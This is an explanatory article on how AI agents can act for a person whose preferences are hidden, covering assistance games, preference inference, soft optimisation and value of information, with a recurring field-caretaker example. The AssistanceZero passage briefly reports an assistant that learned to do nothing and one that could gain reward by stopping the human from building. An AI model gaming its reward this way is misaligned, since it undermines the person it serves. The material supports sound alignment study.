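# Acting well when the human preference to be served is hidden, slow to appear or costly to learn

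## What it means to act on a preference one cannot see

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and what it wants. Its standard models assume that the agent knows what it wants and is unsure only about the world. But many agents choose on someone else's behalf and may not know what that person wants. An agent might be a trustee managing money for a child whose tastes have yet to form, or a software assistant acting for a user who has typed one sentence. Economists and computer scientists have studied such cases for decades, and the literature has grown as designers of AI systems have faced the same problem, because a machine cannot directly read the wishes it should serve. The human preference that the agent should serve is the *target preference*.

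In the standard model, an agent chooses among actions, each leading to an outcome that may depend on facts the agent does not know. A utility function assigns every outcome a number, higher for outcomes that the person likes better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella before she knows if it will rain. Under expected-utility maximisation, she multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and chooses the one with the highest total. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the intuitive case for this rule, which is that a choice should take account of everything an action might bring about and give proportionally more weight to more likely outcomes.

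The walker knows her tastes and is unsure of the weather. An agent serving someone else may know exactly what each action will produce and still not know how good the result is. In the model that Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) use in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, only the human knows the utility function and the machine has to learn it. Such an agent can spread its belief over several candidate utility functions, giving each candidate u a probability P(u), and score an action a by

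E[U(a)] = Σ P(u) · u(a)

where the sum runs over the candidates, and u(a) stands for the expected utility of a if u is the true function. The computer scientist Boutilier (2003) discusses this quantity under the name "expected expected utility", since the agent averages over outcomes and then again over utility functions.

The example used throughout is an agent who manages a field for an absent owner. The owner likes either orchards or meadows, and the agent assigns a probability of 0.7 to orchards. Planting what the owner likes is worth 10, planting the other is worth −10, and leaving the field alone is worth 2 in either case.

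| Action | She likes orchards (0.7) | She likes meadows (0.3) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant an orchard | 10 | −10 | 4 |
| Plant a meadow | −10 | 10 | −4 |
| Leave the field alone | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The orchard's 4 comes from 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, and the orchard wins.

### Why the agent does not know

At least four different obstacles can stand between the agent and the owner's taste.

A person's behaviour may not reveal her preference. Suppose neighbours report that the owner used to mow the field every June. She may love meadows, or she may have been clearing the ground for trees she never planted. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) proves a general version of this problem. It models a person as a reward function (what she wants) and a planner (how she turns wants into behaviour). For any observed behaviour and any reward function,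 some planner connects the two. The proof is trivial, because one possible planner produces that behaviour whatever the person wants. Behaviour therefore narrows down the preference only if the agent already assumes something about how the person makes choices.

The agent may also learn the preference late. The owner of the field may not write until next spring, halfway through the planting season. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) gives the example of a driver between passengers, who does not yet know the next destination but can already choose where to wait.

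In other cases, the agent can learn the owner's preference by writing to her, but letters take her time and the agent's. Benavoli and colleagues analyse how the cost of sending a message changes the best strategy in an assistance game, a cooperative game in which the human and the agent share a payoff that only the human knows.

A preference can also be hidden because it is defined by a computation that nobody can run to the end. *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models* (2015) comes close to this case. It defines the extent to which a utility function belongs to a physical structure, such as a person, as the probability of that function given the structure. An agent could have a full description of the person and a full statement of this rule and still not know whether the person prefers orchards or meadows, because working it out would take more computing power than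 the agent has. Observing the person further would not help. Philosophers call uncertainty about the output of a fully specified computation *logical uncertainty*.

These obstacles call for different remedies, and a real agent may face several at once. But when the agent has to choose, each can leave it in the same position, with a set of candidate utility functions and a probability for each.

### The averaging result

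In the simplest case, an agent that is unsure of its goal need not act more gently than one that is sure.

Let ū be the average utility function: for each outcome o, ū(o) = Σ P(u) · u(o). The agent's score for an action is an average over candidate functions of an average over outcomes. The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the score equals

Σ P(o | a) · ū(o)

and this is the ordinary expected utility of a for an agent whose one known utility function is ū. The step needs the action to leave the probabilities of the candidates alone. An agent that could talk the owner into liking orchards would break it.

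The same holds for agents that act over many steps. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for Markov decision processes, models in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. For a fixed policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, the total discounted reward is a weighted sum of the states' rewards, with weights that depend only on the policy and the environment. Because this sum is linear in the rewards, its expected value under uncertain rewards equals its value under the mean reward. The policy that is best for the mean reward is therefore best overall. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) restates the result for any distribution over reward functions.

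Ramachandran and Amir also claim that the same policy minimises a family of other measures of expected loss, but their proof supports this only where the measure is a plain sum. The proof relies on the average of a sum being the sum of the averages, and no such rule holds in general for squares and roots. This small gap matters later, because an agent that dislikes bad cases applies a non-linear measure of this kind.

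In the field example, this result means that a caretaker who is certain that the owner values orchard, meadow and bare field at 4, −4 and 2 acts exactly as the uncertain caretaker does. If a hundred varieties of apple were available and one raised the average value from 4 to 4.001, both would plant that one. Uncertainty changes the function the agent maximises, but the agent still maximises it just as hard.

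An agent that maximises expected value can still choose modestly. If it assigns probability p to the owner preferring an orchard, planting one has an expected value of 20p − 10, which exceeds the 2 from leaving the field alone only when p is above 0.6. By symmetry, planting a meadow is best only when p is below 0.4. In between, the agent leaves the field alone, although no possible owner ranks that first. It does so because the two strong tastes cancel in the average it maximises, not out of restraint.

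### Whether the numbers share a scale

The averaging result requires an orchard lover's 10 and a meadow lover's 10 to be equal amounts on a common scale. Standard utility theory does not guarantee this. Multiplying every number in a utility function by three, or adding a hundred to each, leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, including those among gambles. The choice of unit therefore does not affect decisions for one person with a known utility function, but it can change them when the agent averages over candidate functions. Boutilier warns that decisions by expected expected utility are sensitive to how each function is written down.

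In the field example, the best action depends on the units used for each owner's preferences. If we keep the orchard lover's numbers and multiply all of the meadow lover's by a factor k, the orchard is worth 7 − 3k, the meadow 3k − 7, and leaving the field alone 1.4 + 0.6k. The orchard is best when k is below about 1.56, leaving the field alone is best from there up to 3.5, and the meadow is best beyond 3.5. The choice of unit can therefore make any of the three actions best, even though the probabilities and both owners' preferences haven't changed. Adding a constant to all of one owner's numbers doesn't change which action is best, because it raises the value of all three equally.

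One response is to normalise, which means putting every candidate preference on a standard scale, but there are many ways to do this. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a preference as a list of weights on different features of an outcome, and uses two conventions. In the first, the weights sum to one, and in the second, they form a vector of length one. The two are interchangeable for identifying one person's priorities, but not for averaging over rival candidates. A candidate that puts all its weight on one feature has the same weights under both conventions, while one that weights two features equally counts for 41 per cent more under the second.

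Writers on moral uncertainty, who ask how to act when unsure which ethical theory is correct, face the same problem. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) points out that a theory measured in "micro-utils" will swamp one measured in "utils", and suggests that theories as different as utilitarianism and deontology may have no common scale. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) proves that, for any credence below one half, one can construct a theory that has only that credence and still dictates the choice under averaging. In the field example, adding a one-in-a-thousand chance that the owner abhors planting of any kind and values it at −10,000 lowers the orchard's expected value from 4 to about −6, so a possibility the agent hardly believes determines the choice. More elaborate rules for combining objectives, such as a "parliament" of theories that vote,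 do not clearly avoid the exchange-rate problem. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) finds a version of it in each rule it considers.

The field example avoids fanaticism by stipulating that both candidates run from −10 to 10. This assumes that the owner cares equally strongly whichever taste she has. The agent could ask how many days' work she would give up to have the right planting, and use days of work as the unit. But it would still have to assume that a day's work matters equally to her under both hypotheses, and none of her choices could confirm that. The assumption is tolerable for two candidate tastes in one owner, but much shakier for rival moral theories.

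Giving her a utility function at all is a further idealisation. Benavoli and colleagues argue that people sometimes find two options incomparable. Someone forced to pick between them may pick differently on different days, and an agent that assigns one number to each option will wrongly treat this as irrationality.

### What can make uncertainty matter

Even if we assume a common scale, the averaging result depends on three conditions, and the agent's behaviour can change qualitatively when one of them fails.

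Maximising average reward assumes that the agent will learn nothing more. If it learns the owner's wishes before it plants, it gets 10 whichever planting she prefers, against 4 for planting an orchard now. The difference of 6 gives it a reason to ask, to wait, or to keep the ground suitable for either planting. Turner and colleagues show formally that when the agent expects to learn the true reward later, its best policy trades average reward against its ability to pursue a range of possible goals. As the expected time of learning goes to infinity, maximising the average becomes optimal.

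The result also assumes that the agent cares about the average. An agent that counts losses double would value the orchard at 7 − 6 = 1 and leave the field alone, as would an agent with any weight on losses above five thirds. The extreme case is maximin, which takes the action whose worst case is best. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2* credits this rule to Wald. The worst cases here are −10, −10 and 2, so maximin also leaves the field alone, and would do so even if the chance of orchards were 0.99.

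Such risk aversion needs a separate justification. If the payoffs already reflect how the owner feels about gambles, any risk aversion the agent adds is its own attitude, not hers. Ignorance does not automatically justify adding it either. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, and concludes that doing so does not by itself justify pessimism.

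Finally, the result assumes that the probabilities are well founded. The figure of 0.7 may have come from neighbours' gossip, and if the evidence supports only 0.55, the orchard is the wrong choice. The *AISC team report soft optimization Bayes and Goodhart*, by a 2023 research group, states that expected-utility maximisation is always optimal when beliefs about the true utility function are well calibrated, but that an agent can be very sensitive to a badly specified starting belief. The report also argues that, in practice, an agent could neither specify the ideal beliefs nor compute them exactly.

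### Hard, soft and cautious

An agent's *proxy* is the estimate of the target preference that it uses to rank its actions. The average utility function is also a proxy, and it is faithful only to the extent that the probabilities behind it are right. *Hard optimisation* means always taking the action that ranks highest on the proxy. *Soft optimisation* means limiting how strongly the agent selects for a high estimate.

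*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2026) studies best-of-N sampling, a technique for language models in which a system draws N answers from a reference policy, scores them with a proxy reward model and keeps the one with the highest score. The strength of selection is easy to see from N. When N is one, there is no selection, and as N grows, the result depends more on the proxy. The reference policy serves as a *reference distribution*, a trusted spread of ordinary actions from which a soft optimiser departs only to a limited degree.

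In the field example, a soft optimiser might start from equal chances on the three actions, discard the worst third, and pick at random from the rest. It would plant an orchard half the time and leave the field alone half the time, for an expected value of 3 where the hard optimiser gets 4. The expected value of a lottery over actions is a weighted average of their separate values, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. An agent that wants the highest expected value, trusts its probabilities and will learn nothing new therefore gains nothing from softness and usually loses value. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* accepts that, given complete trust in the distribution over utility functions, one would simply take the policy with the highest expected value. It argues for softness when that trust is missing, because a search for the highest estimate also tends to find estimates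 that are too high. This is the root of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once something optimises the proxy.

Softness is different from caution. A cautious agent changes how it ranks actions, for instance by counting losses double or looking only at worst cases, but it may still choose the top-ranked action every time. In the field example, maximin is both cautious and hard, because it always leaves the ground bare. The soft optimiser above is less cautious, since it still has a 15 per cent chance of planting an orchard for a meadow lover.

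*Soft optimizer*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, distinguishes limiting a machine's side effects from limiting how hard it optimises, using the example of a machine told to paint one car pink. If the machine is penalised for side effects, it may take bizarre steps to remove the last trace of them, which is still hard optimisation, though of a cautious goal. Capping the reward at one pink car does not make the machine soft either, because a 0.9999 chance of success still outranks 0.999, and it can always put in more effort to improve its chances. A soft optimiser, which does not try very hard, may still find an easy plan that covers the galaxy in pink cars, because limiting its search does not by itself steer it away from such plans.

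## Learning the preference while acting on it

The caretaker in the field example chose once, using fixed probabilities. But often the owner is still around. She walks past, orders from a catalogue, or pulls up something the caretaker has planted, and each act is evidence of what she likes. An agent working alongside her can learn its goal as it works, and how much it learns depends partly on what it does.

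### The assistance game

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed the standard model of an agent that learns a person's preference while acting on it. Inverse reinforcement learning is the older technique of inferring a person's reward function from her behaviour. The agent should not adopt the inferred reward as its own. A robot that watches someone make coffee every morning should learn that she wants coffee, but it should not start wanting coffee itself. In the cooperative version, which later writers call an assistance game, the agent's fixed aim is to maximise the human's reward, whatever that turns out to be.

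The game has two players, a human and an agent, and the following parts:

- a set of states of the world, which both players can see (what is growing in the field);
- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of each next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible preferences, of which the true one, θ, is visible only to the human;
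- a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which pays both players the same amount;
- a starting distribution over states and preferences, which both players know (the 0.7 for orchards belongs here);
- a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The first state and θ are drawn at random, and only the human is told θ. At every step, both players see the state, choose their actions, receive the same reward and see what the other did. The human's policy may depend on θ, but the agent's can depend only on what it has observed. Because they share the reward, the human benefits from teaching the agent about θ and the agent benefits from learning about it, although neither behavior is written into the rules.

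Now fix the human's policy, π_H(a | s, θ), which is the probability that she takes action a in state s if her preference is θ. She becomes part of the agent's environment, and the game turns into a planning problem for one player. Computer scientists call it a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, meaning a Markov decision process in which the agent cannot see part of the state. Here the unseen part is θ, and each of her actions gives the agent a noisy reading of it. After each action, the agent updates its belief b by Bayes' rule:

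b′(θ) ∝ b(θ) · π_H(a | s, θ)

The agent then values its actions both for the reward they bring and for what it learns from them. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues credit this reduction to Shah and colleagues' *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020).

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a related result without fixing the human's policy first. The best pair of policies is also the solution of a POMDP, which has only as many hidden states as the number of world states times the number of possible preferences. But the planner must choose what the human would do under every possible preference, so the number of options it compares grows exponentially with the size of Θ. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, removed this exponential factor by using the fact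 that the human already knows everything relevant. A more basic difficulty is that the joint solution treats both players as programmable, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede is infeasible with people, so in practice the designer has to supply a model of how the human behaves.

### From a choice to a belief

The usual model is Boltzmann rationality, on which people tend to pick better options and make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, write it in essentially this form:

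P(a | θ) = exp(β · Q(a; θ)) / Σ exp(β · Q(a′; θ))

Here Q(a; θ) is the value of action a to someone with preference θ, and the sum runs over all the actions available to her. The number β measures how reliably she chooses well. At β = 0 she picks at random, and when β is large she almost always picks the best action.

Suppose the owner of the field has money for either a bundle of saplings or a sack of wildflower seed, and she buys the seed. To a meadow lover the seed is worth 1 more than the saplings, and to an orchard lover it is worth 1 less. With β = 1, a meadow lover buys seed with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73, and an orchard lover with probability 0.27. The agent began at 0.7 for orchards, so its new probability is

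(0.7 × 0.27) / (0.7 × 0.27 + 0.3 × 0.73) ≈ 0.46

Planting either way is now worth less than 1 on average, and leaving the field alone is still worth 2, so the agent leaves it alone. With other values of β, the same purchase leads to other actions:

| Assumed β | Probability of orchards after the purchase | Best action | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | Plant an orchard | 4 |
| 1 | 0.46 | Leave the field alone | 2 |
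| 2 | 0.24 | Plant a meadow | 5.2 |

The switches occur at β values of about 0.44 and 1.25. The agent cannot solve the problem by measuring utilities more carefully, because β and the utilities enter the formula only as a product. Doubling β has the same effect on predicted choices as doubling every utility.

The model's result also depends on how one counts the options. Suppose three shops sell identical saplings and only one sells seed. If the agent counts four separate options, it expects both types of owner to buy seed less often, and orchard lovers much less often. At β = 1 the probability of orchards then falls to 0.35, and the agent plants a meadow. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this known artefact by merging actions with equivalent effects, which requires the designer to decide in advance which differences the person cares about.

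### Why behaviour does not fix the preference

An agent cannot, in general, learn β or a better model of the person by watching her for longer. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* shows that any reward function fits any behaviour. This holds even if the agent can already predict everything the person will do, so further watching adds nothing. By contrast, when a rational person's choices in one setting fit several preferences, the agent can resolve the ambiguity by watching her in other settings.

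The paper constructs three explanations that fit any behaviour. In the first, the person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine. In the second, she wants to do exactly what she does. In the third, she wants the opposite and always picks the worst option. An agent that set β to −1 in the field example would reason as in the third explanation. It would treat the purchase of seed as evidence of a preference for orchards, raise the probability of that preference to 0.86 and plant trees.

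Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out these accounts, absurd as they seem. The paper measures simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes an explanation. Any explanation that fits the behaviour can generate it, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. A few extra lines of code turn that description into any of the three absurd accounts, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. A realistic account of someone who likes meadows, forgets things and underestimates winter takes more code. Reversing both the preference and the way she chooses barely changes the length, so simplicity cannot distinguish the realistic account from the reversed one. The argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and one could rig a language to give the realistic account the shortest code.

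If the agent assumes nothing about how the person chooses, then whatever policy it follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half of the largest possible loss. But people infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree about who is behaving irrationally. The paper concludes that they must share assumptions about what people want and how they go wrong, and that a designer would have to build these assumptions into a machine.

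The assumptions in use have different drawbacks. Boltzmann rationality treats mistakes as random, so an agent that relies on it will take a repeated mistake as evidence of a preference. If the owner buys seed three years running only because the shop stacks it by the till, an agent with β = 1 ends up 90 per cent sure that she loves meadows. A designer can instead list particular biases and have the agent infer them together with the preference. *More Than Irrational* (2025) does this for cognitive limits, with an assistant that tracks both the person's limits and her changing state of mind. Standard planning methods often struggle with the large space of beliefs that results, and the agent will still mistake any bias missing from the list for a preference.

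Most versions also assume that the human knows what she wants. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and studies a person who learns the value of each option only by trying it. Methods that treat her choices as nearly optimal can then fail, because an early choice may be an experiment that does not yet reveal a preference. For example, an owner may sow a strip of wildflowers to see whether she likes them.

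### Learning first, or learning during the task

An agent with a good model of the human could use it in two ways. It could first estimate her preference and then optimise the estimate, or it could treat learning and acting as one problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that if the agent estimates first, the averaging result applies once learning has stopped. From then on the agent has no reason to find out more, and nothing she does can change its plan.

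An agent that solves one combined problem behaves differently in several ways:

- It reduces its uncertainty where this matters for its decisions, a point that *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) credits to Shah and colleagues. A caretaker need not find out which apples the owner prefers until she seems likely to want an orchard at all.
- It starts on work that suits every likely preference, such as clearing brambles, and leaves the rest until it knows more.
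- It treats a correction as information about the goal. If the owner pulls up one sapling, the caretaker reconsiders the whole row.
- It may accept a small loss for the sake of what it will learn, for instance by planting a trial corner or paying to ask a question.

A designer can recover some of this by re-estimating the preference periodically. But an agent that optimises its latest estimate between updates will not choose actions to learn more about the preference.

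Treating learning and acting as one problem also changes what the human should do. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one of each is worth 1. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, and it would follow with 90 more, worth 45.9. By making one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot responds with 50 of each, worth 50.

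Making one of each leads to a total of 51 and making two staples leads to 92(1 − θ), so she should make one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92. Inverse reinforcement learning typically assumes that the demonstrator is simply doing the task well. That assumption fails here because a demonstrator who understands the robot has reason to act differently.

The same team tested this on a simulated robot navigating a grid, with 500 randomly drawn reward functions. Demonstrations designed to teach led to better results than expert demonstrations on every measure. The robot did best when it expected a moderately noisy teacher. It learned nothing if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfection, too many preferences predicted the same path, so the teacher could not show the robot which one was correct.

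### Whether the agent recognises teaching

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac examine what happens when the agent does not recognise that the human is teaching it. In their block-building game, a human and a robot have built a tower of two blocks, and each will add one more, the human first. Plan A puts both new blocks beside the tower, and Plan B puts one beside it and one on top. Each correct block adds 1 to the score and each wrong one subtracts 1.

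The human wants plan A and places her block beside the tower. The robot assumes she is acting as she would alone. Someone building A alone would always make that move, and someone building B alone would make it half the time. If the robot began with probability b for plan A, it now assigns 2b/(1 + b). If b is 0.2, the new probability is only one third, so the robot completes plan B. This calculation already assumes a perfectly rational human, so a higher β would not help. She can't place her block on top either, because that would spoil plan A. Whenever b is below one third, she cannot get plan A.

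Their remedy is a robot that assumes the human has foreseen how a literal-minded robot would read her. Someone who wanted plan B would do better to place her block on top, because that would be unambiguous. The robot therefore takes a block beside the tower to mean plan A, and its belief in A approaches certainty as the assumed β grows. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning yields an optimal pair of policies if every preference has signalling actions that no other preference shares and signalling carries no penalty for the human. The computing time grows only with the product of the number of preferences, the number of human actions and the number of robot actions.

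The method's weakness is that real people may not be signalling. Suppose the starting probability is again 0.2, but the human ignores the robot. If she wants plan B, she starts beside the tower half the time, and the robot that looks for signals then wrongly builds A. That robot succeeds in 60 per cent of games, compared with 80 per cent for the literal robot. If the human does signal, the robot that looks for signals always succeeds, while the literal robot still succeeds in 80 per cent of games. In this example, looking for signals therefore does better only if more than half of people are signalling.

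Lazarski and Fernández Fisac respond that a robot of this kind is more responsive to what people do, whether or not its model of them is accurate, and so leaves them more control over the outcome. They call it corrigible in this sense, which is narrower than a willingness to be switched off. But their tests are calculations within this same game, with no human players. Also, when b is below one third and the imagined literal robot rarely errs, the human's two moves are almost equally good for her under either plan, so only an extremely precise chooser would reliably pick the informative one.

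### AssistanceZero and the Minecraft test

Earlier experiments on assistance games involved fewer than 20 possible preferences. Laidlaw and colleagues built a game with more than 10^400. In it, a human and an assistant build a house in a simplified version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 positions with ten types of block. Only the human sees the plan for the house. Both players gain a point whenever either of them places or removes a block correctly, and lose a point when either does so incorrectly.

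Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns by trial and error, with a simulated human partner. Early in training most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, and it learned to do almost nothing. The best variant built 7 per cent of the house. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped slightly but changed its objective. They warn that such an assistant could earn more reward by stopping the human from building, so that it could place the blocks itself.

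The paper's own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. A neural network estimates which block belongs at each position and what the human will do next. A tree search then simulates possible sequences of actions and scores each step by its average reward over the predicted plans. With the same simulated human, this assistant built 27 per cent of the house. The human's actions fell from 200 to 158, and the completed share of the house rose from 71 to 80 per cent.

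The team also compared eight models of the human, using recordings of five people building houses. The models that assumed people pursue reward nearly optimally, including one that approximated Boltzmann rationality, predicted real actions badly. The Boltzmann-like model finished 96 per cent of a house in five minutes, while people finished 42 per cent. Assistants trained with these reward-based models performed worst. The best results came from combining imitation of the recorded players with some planning. This is direct evidence against relying on the plain Boltzmann model, at least in this task. But the experimenters could test the models this way only because they had given each player a blueprint and assumed she wanted to build that house, and few records of ordinary life include the person's goal.

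In the final test, 16 people each built one house under several conditions. On average, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, an expert human assistant's at 4.0, and that of an assistant trained to imitate the expert at 1.7. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than when building alone. AssistanceZero also behaved in some of the ways the theory predicts. It dug foundations before it had much information about the house, and when a player removed one block from a wall that was too high, it removed the other excess blocks.

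The study is small and covers only one kind of preference. Everyone wants a house from the same family of designs, and a simple count of blocks defines success. Laidlaw and colleagues outline how to train language models in the same way, with tasks as hidden preferences and a second model as judge, but did not try it.

### What learning can guarantee

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove guarantees for an assistant in a repeated game. In each of T rounds, the human has a preference, which may change between rounds, and takes an action. The assistant sees the action but not the preference and responds. Both players then see their shared reward, which is between 0 and 1. The measure of failure is regret, the gap between the total reward they earn and what the best fixed pair of policies, chosen in hindsight, would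 have earned.

Part of the difficulty is computational. Suppose the owner of the field can signal only by hanging out one of three flags. The caretaker assigns one job to each flag, so he can do at most three different jobs, and each job satisfies some of her possible wishes. He needs to find the three jobs that together satisfy the most wishes, which is the maximum coverage problem. As the numbers of flags and jobs grow, no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63 per cent) of the optimum, unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that the same limit applies to learning in assistance games.

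They also give efficient algorithms that reach it. Over T rounds, total regret measured against 63 per cent of the best achievable reward grows no faster than T^(3/4), ignoring logarithmic factors, so the average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. Halving the bound on this average takes about 16 times as many rounds. If the two players agree on a code beforehand, regret grows only as the square root of T, and halving the bound takes about four times as many rounds. In the proof, the human rarely changes her policy, which gives the assistant time to adapt.

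These guarantees apply to a pair of algorithms, one of which the human must run, but real people will not follow it. The analysis also does not resolve the case of a long task with a single unchanging preference, which is the caretaker's situation.

The players can learn even if the wishes come in the worst possible order, as long as that order is fixed before play begins. If an adversary can choose each wish after seeing how the players have behaved so far, learning can fail. In one example, there are three possible wishes, two flags, and a reward of 1 whenever the caretaker identifies the wish correctly. In hindsight, some fixed code would have succeeded at least two thirds of the time. But the owner and the caretaker choose their policies separately in each round, and the adversary can always find a wish they will get right with probability at most one half. However long they play, they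 average at least a sixth of a point less per round than the best fixed code.

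## Deciding when a question is worth its cost

An agent in an assistance game can learn what the human wants by watching what she does or by asking her. A caretaker who writes to the owner of a field might learn from her reply what years of watching would not tell him, but waiting for it would delay the planting, and answering would take up part of her afternoon. He has to decide whether to write before he knows what she will say.

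### What an answer is worth

The *value of information* is how much the expected result improves if the agent learns something before it chooses. For a question q with possible replies r, it is

VOI(q) = Σ P(r | q) · max E[U(a) | r] − max E[U(a)]

where the sum runs over the replies and each maximum is over the actions a. To find the first term, the agent considers each reply in turn, updates its probabilities, finds the action that would then be best, and weights that action's expected value by the chance of getting the reply. The second term is the expected value of the best action without asking. The same formula applies if the agent buys an hour of computation instead of a reply.

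A question is worth asking if this value exceeds its cost. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, includes both the person's mental effort and the time the question takes in the cost. The cost has to be in the same units as the payoffs, which raises the problem of a common scale again. Boutilier suggests that anyone troubled by this should think of utilities as amounts of money.

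In the field example, a perfect answer from the owner raises the expected value from 4 to 10, so the caretaker should write if the letter costs less than 6.

Suppose her answer is right only 90 per cent of the time, whichever planting she prefers. He will read "orchard" with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. The probability that she prefers an orchard is then 0.63/0.66, or about 0.95, and planting one is worth about 9.1. He will read "meadow" with probability 0.34, and planting a meadow is then worth about 5.9. The weighted average is 8, so the question is worth 4.

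| Accuracy of the reply | If she writes "orchard" | If she writes "meadow" | Expected value | Value of asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Plant an orchard | Plant a meadow | 10 | 6 |
| 90% | Plant an orchard | Plant a meadow | 8 | 4 |
| 75% | Plant an orchard | Leave the field alone | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| 60% | Plant an orchard | Plant an orchard | 4 | 0 |

At 60 per cent accuracy the letter is worth nothing, although the caretaker learns something from it. A reply of "orchard" raises his probability for orchards from 0.7 to 0.78, and a reply of "meadow" lowers it to 0.61. But an orchard is the best choice whenever this probability is above 0.6, so he plants one in either case. A question has value only if some possible reply would change what the agent does. For this letter, that requires an accuracy above about 61 per cent.

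The same calculation gives a stopping rule. Suppose each letter costs 1 and each reply has an independent 10 per cent chance of being wrong. If the first reply is "orchard", a second letter is worth nothing, because even a contradictory reply would only return the probability that she wants an orchard to 0.7, and the caretaker would still plant one. If the first reply is "meadow", a second letter is worth 8 − 5.9 = 2.1, which is more than it costs, so he writes again. If she then answers "orchard", the two replies cancel out and the probability returns to 0.7. If she repeats "meadow", he stops asking and plants a meadow.

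### Uncertainty that does not matter

An agent that instead asks whichever question removes the most uncertainty may learn something that doesn't affect what it does. Suppose the caretaker also has no idea which of eight kinds of rose the owner likes best, and no rose will grow in the field. Information theorists measure uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. Asking about roses would remove 3 bits, while asking about orchards and meadows would remove only 0.88, because the caretaker already leans towards orchards. A caretaker who only wants to reduce his uncertainty therefore asks about roses. The answer doesn't change what he plants, so the question is worth 0 to him, compared with 6 for the question about orchards and meadows.

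Boutilier points out that an agent can usually make the best decision without knowing the whole utility function. The utility of an outcome that cannot occur does not affect the choice, and even relevant information may improve the decision too little to be worth asking for.

A question can also concern the right trade-off and still reveal nothing about a person's preferences, because everyone would answer it the same way. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, analyse this problem for preferences inferred from observed decisions. No official would quarantine a traveller who has a perfectly accurate negative test, so that decision does not show whether the official puts public health or freedom of movement first. If the traveller has symptoms and no test, the official must weigh the risk of infection against the traveller's freedom, and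 the choice reveals which matters more to them.

In their model, someone makes a yes-or-no decision on incomplete evidence. A wrong "yes" carries a loss of c and a wrong "no" a loss of 1 − c, so the best rule is to say yes when the probability that yes is correct is at least c. If every case is clear-cut, an observer cannot identify c. If some cases are uncertain, the number of decisions needed to estimate c to within ε grows in proportion to 1/(p·ε), where p measures how often cases fall close to the decision-maker's threshold. Halving the error therefore takes about twice as many decisions. Similarly, the caretaker can learn how the owner weighs two things only by asking about an offer that some owners would accept and others would refuse.

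### Preference elicitation

Researchers in medicine and economics had practical reasons to ask fewer questions long before anyone applied the idea to robots. *Preference elicitation* means finding out a person's utilities by asking. A common method is the standard gamble, which offers a choice between a certain outcome and a lottery between the best and worst outcomes. For example, an interviewer may ask a patient whether she would take a pill that cures her condition with probability p and otherwise kills her painlessly. The interviewer varies p until her answer changes, and that value of p is her utility for living with the condition. Measuring dozens of outcomes this way could take hours.

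Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, proposed asking only what the decision requires. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. It starts with a probability distribution over utility functions, estimated from earlier patients.
2. It finds the best treatment strategy for the average utilities.
3. It estimates the expected loss from stopping now, which is the average gap between this strategy and the best one for each possible patient. If the loss is below a set threshold, it recommends the strategy and stops.
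4. Otherwise, it asks the gamble question with the highest value of information, updates the distribution and returns to step 2.

The expected loss in step 3 equals the value of learning the patient's whole utility function. In the field example it is 6. No series of questions can be worth more than this, so the agent should stop asking once the expected loss falls below the cost of asking one question.

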